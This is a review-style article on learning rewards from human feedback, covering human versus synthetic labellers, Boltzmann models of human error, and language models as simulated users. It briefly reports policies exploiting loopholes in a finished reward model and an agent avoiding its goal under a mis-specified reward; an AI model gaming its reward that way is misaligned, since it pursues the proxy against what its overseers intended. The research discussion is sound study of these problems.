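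On seven Atari games, policies trained on 5,500 human labels per game mostly did about as well as those trained on synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They often matched policies trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds are confusing in that game. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score rewards only overtaking. The results for individual tasks are weak evidence, however, because each human result is a single run and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks.

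In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison on nine games, starting each policy from expert demonstrations. Human and synthetic labels gave similar results in most games, but human labels gave better results in Beamrider and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Ibarz and colleagues also looked for the causes and found that contractors gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. Montezuma's Revenge was especially sensitive to such mistakes. The contractors also cared about things that the score ignores. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which don't lower the score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart. Presumably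 the contractors didn't want that either, so the loss isn't only due to judging the policies by the game score instead of the contractors' own preferences.

Part of the gap may come from how often clips were labelled. The program labelled new clips after every training iteration, while the contractors labelled them about once every 12 iterations, so the contractors were often correcting behaviour that the policy no longer produced.

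### Standing, walking and running

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, ran the most thorough comparison. They trained policies to make a simulated two-legged robot stand, walk or run. For each task, some policies learned from human labels, some from synthetic labels and some from the true reward. Every policy trained for 500,000 steps. Those that learned from labels used 1,000 labelled pairs, collected in ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000.

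Fifty people judged each pair of clips. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. The 2,033 participants gave about 280,000 judgments. The synthetic labeller picked the clip with more true reward, and would have labelled a pair a tie only if the two rewards were exactly equal.

The score is a normalised return, the ratio of a policy's true return to that of a policy trained on the true reward instead of labels, taken at each stage of training and then averaged. A score of 1 means that the two policies did equally well on average.

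Over all of training, policies trained with human labels scored 0.60 for standing, 0.71 for walking and 0.48 for running, compared with 0.82, 0.77 and 0.53 for those trained with synthetic labels. Almost all of this loss arose after the labelling had finished. Up to step 190,000, the human and synthetic scores were within 0.02 of each other on every task. After that, the standing policy averaged 0.96 with synthetic labels but only 0.61 with human ones, barely above its earlier average of 0.59.

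Metcalf and colleagues also examined the first round separately. No policy had yet received any feedback, so people and the program could judge identical clips. After 20,000 further steps of training, human labels produced better policies than the program's on all three tasks (0.66 against 0.54 for standing, for example). The human score of 1.01 for running means that the policy was doing as well as one trained on the true reward for the same short time, not that the robot could run.

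### Why people did better early and worse late

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. Most clips in the first round show a robot thrashing about. People often called two clips equal or were split between them, while the synthetic labeller never labelled a pair as tied.

Suppose two clips have true rewards of 10.0 and 10.1. The synthetic labeller prefers the second, just as it would if the rewards were 10 and 100. Fitting a reward model to that label increases the predicted difference between the clips until other labels limit it. A label of "equal" pulls the predicted difference towards zero, which is much closer to the true difference of 0.1.

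Metcalf and colleagues didn't test this by letting the synthetic labeller declare near-ties, but they did train policies on the 100 first-round pairs that people agreed on most, which leaves out most of the ties. Those policies did worse than ones trained on 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), though not for running. The 100 pairs with the least agreement produced the worst policies on every task. A reward model apparently needs some ties in its training data but can't learn much from ties alone.

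They explain the late disadvantage by suggesting that people struggle to choose once both clips are close to the target behaviour, while the program can still detect small differences in reward. The evidence for this is mixed. People agreed with one another more as training went on, with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) rising from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. For standing, where using people lost the most performance, their labels also matched the program's slightly more often in the last two rounds. If the choices had simply become too hard, one would expect both figures to fall.

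The timing suggests that the end of labelling mattered too. For the last 310,000 steps, each policy was optimising a reward that was no longer being corrected. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new policies on a finished reward model, the policies in three games exploited loopholes in it and scored much worse than policies whose reward model was still receiving labels. In the walking-robot study, policies trained with synthetic labels held up after labelling ended, so the end of labelling can't explain the gap by itself. But a reward model learned from people may have had more loopholes left, in which case a few later rounds of questions might have recovered some of the loss.

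### What the walking-robot figures measure

The true reward used to score the policies also generated the synthetic labels. People worked from a short written description, so a policy can do what they asked for in a way that scores lower. Metcalf and colleagues illustrate an example in which a robot trained to walk from human labels ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once. The score alone doesn't show whether the labellers would have objected.

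A majority vote of 50 people is also much more reliable than one person's choice. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better clip, the majority picks it about 90% of the time. Voting also removes individual quirks and differences of taste, but it keeps mistakes most people share. A household robot or driving assistant would usually learn from one person, so it would probably lose more performance.

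The synthetic labeller was also a perfect oracle, not a Boltzmann labeller. If two clips had rewards of 10.0 and 10.1, a Boltzmann labeller with β = 1 would pick the better one only 52% of the time. Over many such pairs its answers would nearly cancel out, much like ties. It would also make mistakes late in training, when both clips are good. The gap between people and a Boltzmann labeller could therefore be smaller both early and late in training, but this experiment didn't measure it.

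### Results from 2026

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies from fixed recordings of robots, using ten labelled pairs of clips. Their method uses a video model to match unlabelled clips to labelled ones, then copies the preferences to thousands of other pairs. They collected human labels for four robot-arm tasks from four people outside robotics, and took those for the walker and the one-legged hopper from an earlier dataset.

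The average score fell from 78.6 with synthetic labels to 75.5 with human ones, though that average mixes success rates with a different kind of score. The loss was concentrated in the two sets of walker recordings, where scores fell by a combined 24 points, while scores on the other five sets rose by a combined 2 points. On one walker set, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, far more than the variation between training runs would explain, although Luu and colleagues call the drop on the walker slight.

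Training from recordings also limits how much bad labels can hurt performance. Half of the recordings in that walker set come from an expert policy. When Luu and colleagues trained a policy on the whole set with zero reward throughout, it still scored 100.7, so using ten human labels seems to have been worse than using none. On the drawer-opening task, zero reward gave a success rate of 61%, so the small difference between human labels (70.4%) and synthetic ones (71.2%) is less reassuring than it looks.

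The comparison also leaves out a set of hopper recordings that would have favoured human labels. Synthetic labels didn't work on this set with any of the methods tried, even in large numbers. Luu and colleagues used human labels for it in their main experiments, and their method scored 91.1 with ten human labels.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the rating study with eight participants, describes the performance gap between human and simulated ratings as small on Reacher, where a robot arm has to reach a target and stay there. Scores on Reacher are penalties, so 0 would be ideal. The average final score was −27.7 with human ratings and −19.9 with simulated ones. These figures come from separate experiments, which may have differed in some details.

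Participants' ratings were very different from the simulated ones. The program sorted clips into four classes by their true reward, and the researchers gave the learner equal numbers from each class. Participants chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes and sometimes used a class only once. They often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true reward. But they could skip any clip they weren't sure about, and most had a background in computing.

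Some human tests don't measure the performance gap between human and synthetic labels. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) had five volunteers answer 400 questions about a robot opening a window. The paper's method did better than an older one, but they didn't run a matching test with synthetic labels. They also displayed each clip's total reward above it as a guide, so the volunteers could see much of what a synthetic labeller would have used.

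### When the gap is small, large or reversed

The table gives the performance difference wherever researchers published figures for both synthetic and human labellers. Percentages are relative to the synthetic score. The scales differ between studies, so the rows should not be averaged.

| Study and task | Synthetic | People | Difference | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues, all of training: standing | 0.82 | 0.60 | −0.22 | −27% |
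| Walking | 0.77 | 0.71 | −0.06 | −8% |
| Running | 0.53 | 0.48 | −0.05 | −9% |
| The same study, after the first round: standing | 0.54 | 0.66 | +0.12 | +22% |
| Walking | 0.69 | 0.87 | +0.18 | +26% |
| Running | 0.96 | 1.01 | +0.05 | +5% |
| The same study, after the last round: standing | 0.96 | 0.61 | −0.35 | −36% |
| Walking | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.11 | −12% |
| Running | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.07 | −12% |
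| Luu and colleagues: walker, half expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 | −17.3 | −16% |
| Walker, practice recordings | 66.3 | 59.4 | −6.9 | −10% |
| Hopper, half expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 | +3.6 | +3% |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | +1.6 | +2% |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | −0.8 | −1% |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | −1.7 | −3% |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | −0.8 | −1% |
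| *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*: Reacher | −19.9 | −27.7 | −7.7 | 39% further from 0 |

How often people disagree with the program poorly predicts how much performance is lost. In the first round of the walking-robot study, the crowd's labels matched the synthetic ones for 58% of pairs for running and 75% for walking, yet the two kinds of label produced more similar policies for running than for walking. Disagreement about two almost equally bad clips has little effect, but a consistent preference for something the reward ignores can change what the policy learns to do.

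The gap tends to be small when the learner can also use other information, such as good recordings. Cao and colleagues tested in simulation a method that starts from a rough, hand-written reward and corrects it using people's answers. When the synthetic labeller answered 10% of questions wrongly, the top of the range for the Atari contractors, the method pressed a button successfully in 99% of attempts, compared with 16% for an older method without the rough reward. At a 15% error rate, success fell to 46% and 2%, respectively. The loss caused by the same person could therefore range from negligible to very large, depending on the method.

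People do better than a synthetic labeller when their answers contain something useful that the true reward lacks. They gave credit for partial progress in Enduro and for an upright posture on Ant, and they recognised when two clips were equally poor. A more realistic synthetic labeller, such as one that declares near-ties or a language model acting as a user, might reproduce some of these advantages. But giving credit for progress is risky. The contractors in the 2018 Atari study tended to prefer clips where the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the policies ended up repeating fruitless movements.

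Researchers who use synthetic labellers to choose between methods need to know whether human labels would change the ranking, which the size of the loss does not show. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labels to develop and compare methods, at least up to the last round of feedback. But they tested only one preference-based method, so they could not check whether methods rank in the same order with both kinds of label.

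In the rating study, the new method kept most of its advantage over an older one when people replaced the simulated raters. It led by 19 points on Reacher with simulated ratings and by 17 with human ratings. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reported less consistent results. Its own method and one rival did about as well with synthetic labels as with human ones, but another rival did much worse with synthetic labels, so a researcher who tested only with those would have underrated it.

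## Can a more realistic model of people stand in for participants?

If simulated people give different results from real ones, an obvious response is to make the simulation more realistic. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. People differ in ability, so an expert may demonstrate a task almost perfectly while a novice may only be able to judge other people's attempts. Context matters too, since a doctor will probably assess an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also change during an experiment as they learn, get tired or lose interest.

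The usual Boltzmann demonstrator uses the same β for every person and situation, and keeps it fixed over time. Lindner and El-Assady think researchers use such models mainly because they make learning tractable. They welcome the B-Pref benchmark, whose simulated labellers make systematic mistakes, skip some comparisons and give extra weight to the most recent part of a clip. But they note that its designers did not base these behaviours on research into cognitive biases or on human data. Their paper poses 18 research questions and reports no experiments, so evidence on whether realism helps has to come from other studies.

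### Fitting β to the person

The simplest repair keeps the Boltzmann formula and measures β instead of assuming it. Ghosal and colleagues do this in a calibration phase. They give the person a known reward function and ask for demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot. They then choose the β that makes the responses most probable:

β̂ = argmax_β Σ_i [ β r(c_i) − log Σ_c exp(β r(c)) ]

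Here c_i is the person's i-th choice, r is the known reward, and the inner sum runs over every option the person had.

Suppose someone knows the prize in the small maze is north, and goes north seven times, east twice and west once. Their moves average 0.8 in value. A Boltzmann chooser averages 0.66 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 5, and matches this person's average at about β = 2.1. The fit depends only on the average, so someone who went north six times and east four times would get the same β, even though they never took the empty west exit.

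In simulations, the learner inferred the rewards of four tile colours on a 10×10 grid. It fitted β to 20 responses, five for each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, fitting β led to far less regret than assuming β = 1, and to almost as little as knowing the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. A learner that overestimates β treats mistakes, such as a step west in the small maze, as strong evidence about the reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a given mistake under the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises.

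A learner that underestimates β mostly draws weaker conclusions than it could. The researchers also offer a proof that, if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward explains their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. The proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim doesn't hold in general. For instance, if someone always goes north, a reward that also penalises the corridor explains their choices better than the true reward does. The practical advice to err towards a low β still holds, because the learner goes north under either reward. In the simulations, too, underestimating β increased the error in the learned reward but hardly affected regret.

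Fitting β can also compensate for some biases that the Boltzmann formula leaves out. It reduced regret when the simulated people were short-sighted or attended mainly to the most intense moments. For a simulated person with both biases at moderate strength, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 when the learner knew the exact biases.

Measuring β with one reward and using it for another worked for short-sighted people, whose best-fitting β was nearly the same for every reward. It didn't help with optimists, whose best-fitting β varied more, presumably because the effect of optimism depends on where the good and bad outcomes are. With some extreme biases, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β could have identified the right reward.

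### How β changes the best question

A learner that chooses its questions also uses β to predict how much each answer will reveal. Suppose a person faces 16 doors and knows which one hides a prize worth 1. The learner has narrowed the location to four of the doors. It can ask for a demonstration, in which the person opens any of the 16 doors, or ask the person to choose between two of the four. The table gives the information gain in bits.

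| β | Open any of the 16 doors | Choose between two doors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.47 |

At β = 1, the person opens one of the 12 irrelevant doors 68% of the time, which tells the learner nothing. The comparison excludes those doors. At β = 5, the person opens the right door 91% of the time, so a demonstration leaves little doubt about which door is right, while the comparison may be between two doors with nothing behind them.

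Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their grids, even with one β for every kind of feedback. They then separated the effect of β on choosing questions from its effect on interpreting answers. Using the right β to choose questions mattered more when comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations (β = 10 against 0.1) and the learner assumed a β of 1 for both. Using the right β to interpret answers mattered more when demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback and the learner assumed a β of 10, overestimating the reliability of every kind.

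In the human test, seven people aged 21 to 58 each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps per second and making the player's marker keep sliding if they pressed nothing. Participants could take as long as they liked over comparisons, and the screen showed how many steps each route spent on each colour. The learner fitted β to a person's responses for four rewards and then tried to infer the fifth.

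Fitting β reduced regret with demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference with comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the learner chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). This is good evidence that a β measured on one task can carry over to a similar one. But the 35 trials came from only seven people, and participants gave all their responses in a fixed order, so the learner apparently selected from recorded answers rather than asking new questions. The study also didn't include random selection, so it can't show how much active learning helped.

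### Programming particular mistakes

Some researchers program specific errors into simulated people. Chan and colleagues do this by altering one part of value iteration at a time. To simulate someone who overestimates their control over chance events, they raise the probability of each outcome to a power n and rescale the results to sum to 1. If a step succeeds 70% of the time, a simulated person with n = 2 plans as if it succeeded 84% of the time. Other versions lower the discount factor or weigh losses more heavily than gains.

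They used no participants, for two reasons. Researchers can't assign someone a bias, because people already have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Researchers also can't observe a person's true reward. Experimenters can partly overcome both problems, however, as Yu and Ho did by hiding distant squares from their players and paying bonuses.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tried to learn the bias from demonstrations instead of programming it into the learner. Averaged over all the demonstrators, this earned more of the available reward than assuming they were optimal or Boltzmann-rational. But all the demonstrators were synthetic, and Lindner and El-Assady describe the results of work on learning biases as mixed.

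A person may also be unable to do what they want. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee. They want to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. A standard learner compares this attempt with every movement the arm could make, most of which spill less, and infers that the person wants to spill coffee.

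The remedy is to change the options in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Jonnavittula and Losey compare a demonstration only with movements the person could probably have produced: slightly perturbed versions of it, versions with fewer joystick commands, and versions in which the commands change less often. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that overestimates people's options becomes certain of a wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. This approach might also help with the person who misses an opening in a wall, because a learner that leaves the short route through the opening out of the comparison can't treat it as an option the person rejected.

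Ten students tested the method on three robot-arm tasks, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The method led to less regret and less error in the learned reward than either standard Bayesian IRL or a version that considered only perturbed movements, and participants preferred it. The researchers had created the limitations themselves, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved sideways, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with limitations its designers didn't anticipate.

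*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary from state to state, so that a driver could be reliable on an open road and erratic at a roundabout. The model multiplies each state's reward by that state's β, so a square with a reward of 2 and a β of 1 has the same effect as one with a reward of 1 and a β of 2. To separate reward from β, the learner needs data from several people who share a reward, so it can't learn one person's tastes from that person alone. If a state has no reward of its own, like the junction in the small maze, its β has no effect, even though wrong turns happen at junctions. The method recovered the settings of simulated agents that followed its own formula. Lerner planned to test it on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked but did not do so.

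### People who are learning or mistaken

People get better with practice, especially in an unfamiliar environment. Suppose someone in the gravel maze takes the long route three times, then notices the opening and takes the short one. A reward-learning algorithm that assumes people err independently on 5% of walks puts the odds that this person dislikes gravel at 361 to 1. An algorithm that allows for the person discovering the opening late can give the last walk much more weight. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found small examples in which an algorithm could infer more from someone who was still learning than from a noisily rational person. They also found evidence that using the wrong model of the demonstrator can lead to poor inferences.

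Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, analyse two kinds of improving demonstrator. The first has an average loss, compared with the best policy, that shrinks towards zero, and the second gradually approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) treats people's preferences and goals as changing along with their understanding of physics, so the reward to be inferred can change too. Environment design may make these changes more important, because each new maze could make the person start learning again. These theoretical models can't supply the rate at which real people adapt to a series of designed mazes.

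People may also plan sensibly for a world they misunderstand. For *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial in which 211 people helped plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. All participants had the same goal, and none saw the elf attempt a route.

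Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip beside an edge. They then gave feedback by choosing between two plans, dragging points to correct a plan, and placing obstacles to interrupt one. The researchers measured how much this feedback favoured the routes that are best on slippery ground.

People who read that the ground was stable thought slipping was less likely and favoured routes closer to the holes. Their risk ratings accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of the effect on route preference on grassy-looking maps and 0.33 on icy-looking maps. The ratings did not account for a further 0.48 on the grassy-looking maps and 0.66 on the icy-looking ones. A single rating may be too crude to capture what people believed, or some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted.

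The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback. This complicates a suggestion by Ghosal and colleagues that a robot could avoid a bias by asking for a kind of feedback that the bias doesn't affect. They reason that someone comparing two completed attempts doesn't need to predict what actions will do. But participants in the trial compared plans that nobody had carried out, so their beliefs about slipping still mattered. The trial is a strong reason to include mistaken beliefs in a simulation, but Shaheen and colleagues did not infer a reward from the feedback, so it doesn't test whether a learner that allows for such beliefs does better.

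### Training a model on recordings

Researchers can also train a neural network to imitate people, as Kasumba and colleagues did for grid games, instead of choosing a list of mistakes to model. This usually takes a lot of human data. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, reduce the amount by starting with a network that already plays Overcooked almost optimally. The network then only has to learn from the recordings how people fall short of optimal play. In unfamiliar kitchens, their models were more competent and more lifelike than models trained from a random starting point.

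Yang and colleagues wanted to use these models to train AI partners for people. They evaluated the partners in a "simulated user study", which again used simulated people in place of participants. The models also imitate people all pursuing the same known score. A simulated demonstrator for reward learning has to act plausibly under many rewards, and recordings of a single task don't show how behaviour changes with the reward.

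### Language models as simulated users

A language model can take on a character from a short description and answer questions in ordinary language. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether such characters could replace participants in an experiment comparing ways to find out what people want. In most conditions, GPT-4 questioned a person for five minutes and then predicted their judgments of new cases. In others, people labeled articles or wrote a description of their preferences. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three topics: which articles they would read, which strings of text look like email addresses, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

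The researchers then had GPT-4 play the users. For articles, it received a brief biography, such as that of a junior surgeon who runs marathons. For email addresses, it received the exact pattern valid addresses had to match, and for moral questions, it received a position such as Kantianism. On the first two topics, methods that worked better with the simulated users generally worked better with people too. On moral questions, the simulated results did not predict the human ones.

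One sentence about Kantianism gives little detail about anyone's moral views. The agreement on email addresses is more surprising, because real users were less consistent than a fixed pattern. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The ranking of methods apparently didn't depend on such inconsistencies.

The simulation shared a weakness with many Boltzmann tests. GPT-4 wrote the questions, answered them in character and predicted the remaining answers, so the simulated user and the learner had the same associations, such as between an occupation and a taste in articles. The simulation also measured effort by the number of questions, even though people take longer to answer an open-ended question than a yes-or-no one.

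Li and colleagues made good use of their simulated users. They used them to compare three ways of selecting articles for a user to label: at random, by the model's uncertainty, and by variety. All three performed about equally well, so they tested only selection by variety with people. They therefore needed two fewer groups of participants, but risked missing a difference that would have appeared only with people.

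GPT-4 is much less capable than current models, so they may not share its failure on moral questions. But a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for participants. It has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their preferences, and a model that solves a maze easily may be bad at predicting who will miss the opening.

### Changing the person instead of the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues keep the formula that the learner assumes and try to make people's answers fit it, without changing what people want.

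Most reward-learning methods assume that people compare the total reward in two clips, but people may instead judge how good the decisions were. In the researchers' delivery game, each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. A clip in which the vehicle picks up a coin while driving the wrong way has more total reward than one in which it heads straight for the destination but hasn't arrived yet, even though the second clip shows better decisions. The researchers call the decision-based version the regret model because it adds up the value each decision gave up compared with the best one available.

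All participants learned the true reward beforehand. The researchers then showed people each clip's total reward or decision score, trained them to calculate one of these, or changed the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to consider total reward, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and for the decision model they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

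| Change | People per group | Answers closer to total-reward model? | Answers closer to decision model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then test on the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then test on a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |
| Reword the question in a game with random outcomes | 10 | Not tested | Not significantly |

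Showing people the scores isn't possible in practice, because calculating them requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. Training is more practical, but the decision score is harder to work out than a total. People who had learned to calculate it reported more difficulty concentrating by the time they reached the new game. The control group's answers in that game already fitted the decision model fairly well, so training also had less to improve.

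In most cases, the learner recovered a better reward from the altered answers. The exception was the group trained to follow the total-reward model and then tested on the same game. Their answers fitted the model better but led to a worse learned reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of identifying a reward from total-reward comparisons. In the new game, the same training improved the learned reward. The researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test, and the groups were small.

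A simulated labeller fitted to people's answers to one question may be wrong about the same people's answers to another, because wording can change how people answer. In the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked another group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to direct attention to where each path led. The new wording instead shifted answers significantly towards the decision model.

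These interventions work on comparisons, where people already see both options. Training might also make demonstrators more consistent, but a learner that needs trained demonstrators will still have trouble learning from everyone else.

### What a better simulator can do

Researchers can use a varied set of simulated people to test whether a method is fragile. Some can have a low β, some can be optimistic, and others can miss openings or misjudge the chance of slipping. If the gain from design disappears with a plausible simulated person, the method needs work before anyone recruits participants. Researchers can also use simulators to narrow a long list of settings or selection rules, as they did with the language-model characters. Lindner and El-Assady hope that realistic simulations will eventually let researchers evaluate small changes to an algorithm without a user study each time.

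Researchers first have to show that the simulator is realistic enough, and accuracy at predicting people's moves is a poor test of that. A model can predict nearly every move correctly and be wrong only at an easily missed opening, where people's decision may be the only one that reveals whether they mind gravel. Conversely, Yu and Ho's designs worked even though their model predicted moves poorly. A more relevant test is whether the simulator predicts how much design helps with real participants, or at least which of several methods will work best with them.

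The human data for this test should come from people whose behaviour wasn't used to build the simulator, and from environments chosen by the method. A method that looks for revealing mazes will tend to move away from the ordinary mazes on which researchers fitted the simulator, and a simulator that fits well there may not fit well elsewhere. The failure of β-fitting with optimists suggests that the test should also use several rewards. Hong and colleagues' error bound gives reason to expect that a closer model of people will lead to a better learned reward, but nobody can calculate how close a model is without measuring what people do.

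## How can success be measured when a person's true reward is hidden?

Researchers can't calculate regret for a participant whose true reward they don't know. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on people other than themselves. Researchers who do recruit participants need a substitute for the true reward. They can assign participants a reward, ask them what they want, or have them judge the results.

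### Assigning a reward

Experimental economists assign values to outcomes by paying participants for them, an approach Vernon Smith set out in *Experimental economics* (1976). His *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980) states the underlying principle that if choosing costs nothing and two options differ only in how much they pay, people take the one that pays more. An experimenter can therefore make a square in a maze valuable by paying participants to reach it. If the prize pays 10 cents and each square of gravel costs 3 cents, the experimenter can score the learned reward against those amounts.

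With an induced reward, researchers can test whether a method can recover a known objective from real people's behaviour, including their mistakes. The method might still fail with the preferences people already have, which may be vaguer or harder to express as a sum of features.

However, Smith points out that thinking and acting take effort, so the experimenter knows how much an outcome pays but not how much it is worth to the participant after subtracting the effort. If avoiding one square of gravel saves 3 cents but takes 20 more key presses, some participants will cross the gravel. A learner that infers they don't much mind gravel would be right but would score badly when judged against the payments. The usual remedy is to make the payments large compared with the effort. This may be harder in environment design, because each new maze takes effort to understand.

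Participants can also want the money but misunderstand the rules. Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, gave people a card that they could exchange for $2, then used the BDM method to measure its value to them. In this method, the owner names a minimum selling price and sells at a randomly drawn price if it meets that minimum. The best answer is $2, but the method did not recover that value. The answers looked like evidence for the kind of unusual preferences that other researchers had proposed. Cason and Plott attribute the discrepancy to participants misunderstanding the procedure.

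Many reward-learning studies use instructions without payments tied to performance. Smith accepts that role-playing can be informative but warns that its results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task. In their user study of environment design for comparison questions, Tung and colleagues told 25 people that the delivery robot should avoid asphalt roads and that grass might be less energy efficient. They scored the results against a reward with weights of −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −1 for path length. Someone could follow those instructions and still accept a longer or shorter detour than the weights imply. They also suggest that a few outliers in their other task may have come from people who didn't follow the instructions.

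A picture can make the goal clearer. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) showed 101 people a picture of a correctly laid table and asked them to teach a simulated robot where the fork, knife and cup belonged. The picture shows the best arrangement, but not whether a misplaced knife is worse than a misplaced cup. The true weights specify this, so a participant could teach the arrangement perfectly without conveying the whole reward.

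When participants don't adopt the assigned reward, a method that learns their preferences more accurately can get a lower score. Suppose someone ignores the charge for gravel. An accurate method will infer that this person doesn't mind gravel, while a method that has learned little may still include some dislike of gravel from its prior and so score higher under the assigned payments. Randomly assigning participants to methods balances such cases on average, unless the designed mazes cause more people to misunderstand the task.

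### Asking people what they want

Participants can instead write down their own reward, as they did for the driving task in the study of when a learner should stop asking. The researchers can then calculate regret using the participant's own preferences.

But a written reward may be inaccurate. Participants' driving demonstrations were sometimes suboptimal under the rewards they had written. Some of these demonstrations were probably mistakes, but others may have correctly shown what the participants wanted, which would mean the written weights were wrong.

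People also choose very different reward weights for the same task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 participants tuned a reward function for Lunar Lander, and their weights varied especially widely for distance from the pad, tilt, crashing and landing safely. The participants may have wanted different things, or found different weights that produced similar landings.

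People judge a reward function better when they can see what it would do. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), most participants chose better reward functions when they could also see a score for how well each function's ranking of trajectories agreed with a set of preferences. Seeing only the reward function was the least popular condition for 64% of them, and one participant described having to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". A stated reward is therefore more credible if the participant has seen the behaviour it produces and had a chance to revise the reward. Simple quantities, such as a preferred driving speed, are probably easier to state than weights.

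### Asking people to judge the results

Participants can watch the learned behaviour and rate it, or choose between behaviours that two methods have learned. This comes closest to what a user of the system would care about, and participants don't have to express their preferences as numbers.

However, a rating covers only the behaviour the participant saw. A robot may behave well in the environment shown and badly in the next, and a participant may be satisfied with a route because they don't know a better one exists. What people rate also matters, since the participants who rated the method of Tung and colleagues highly were judging its questions, not the robot's eventual routes.

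Judgments also depend on how researchers ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's comparisons by rewording the question. They also cite earlier studies in which annotators answered differently when they believed their answers would train a system. They conclude from these studies and other work that such judgments are more like survey responses than observations of a stable preference.

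Researchers can also set aside some of a participant's choices and test whether the learned reward predicts them. The score can be the share of correct predictions or the log-likelihood, which also accounts for how confident each prediction was. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, note that these scores suit user studies because they don't require the true reward, but depend on which choices the researchers set aside. If most of those choices are easy, almost any sensible reward will predict them. If a person picks their preferred option only 90% of the time, even their true reward will predict only about 90% of their choices.

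A learned reward can also correctly predict every choice between outcomes and still produce bad behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a person chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the person should take it. Suppose the learned reward for winning is only 9. The three outcomes are still ranked correctly, so the learned reward predicts every choice between them by someone who always prefers the higher reward. But the gamble is now worth −0.5 on average, so an agent that maximises the learned reward turns it down.

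The same paper describes a more drastic case, in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But each step now earns 1 point, so the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

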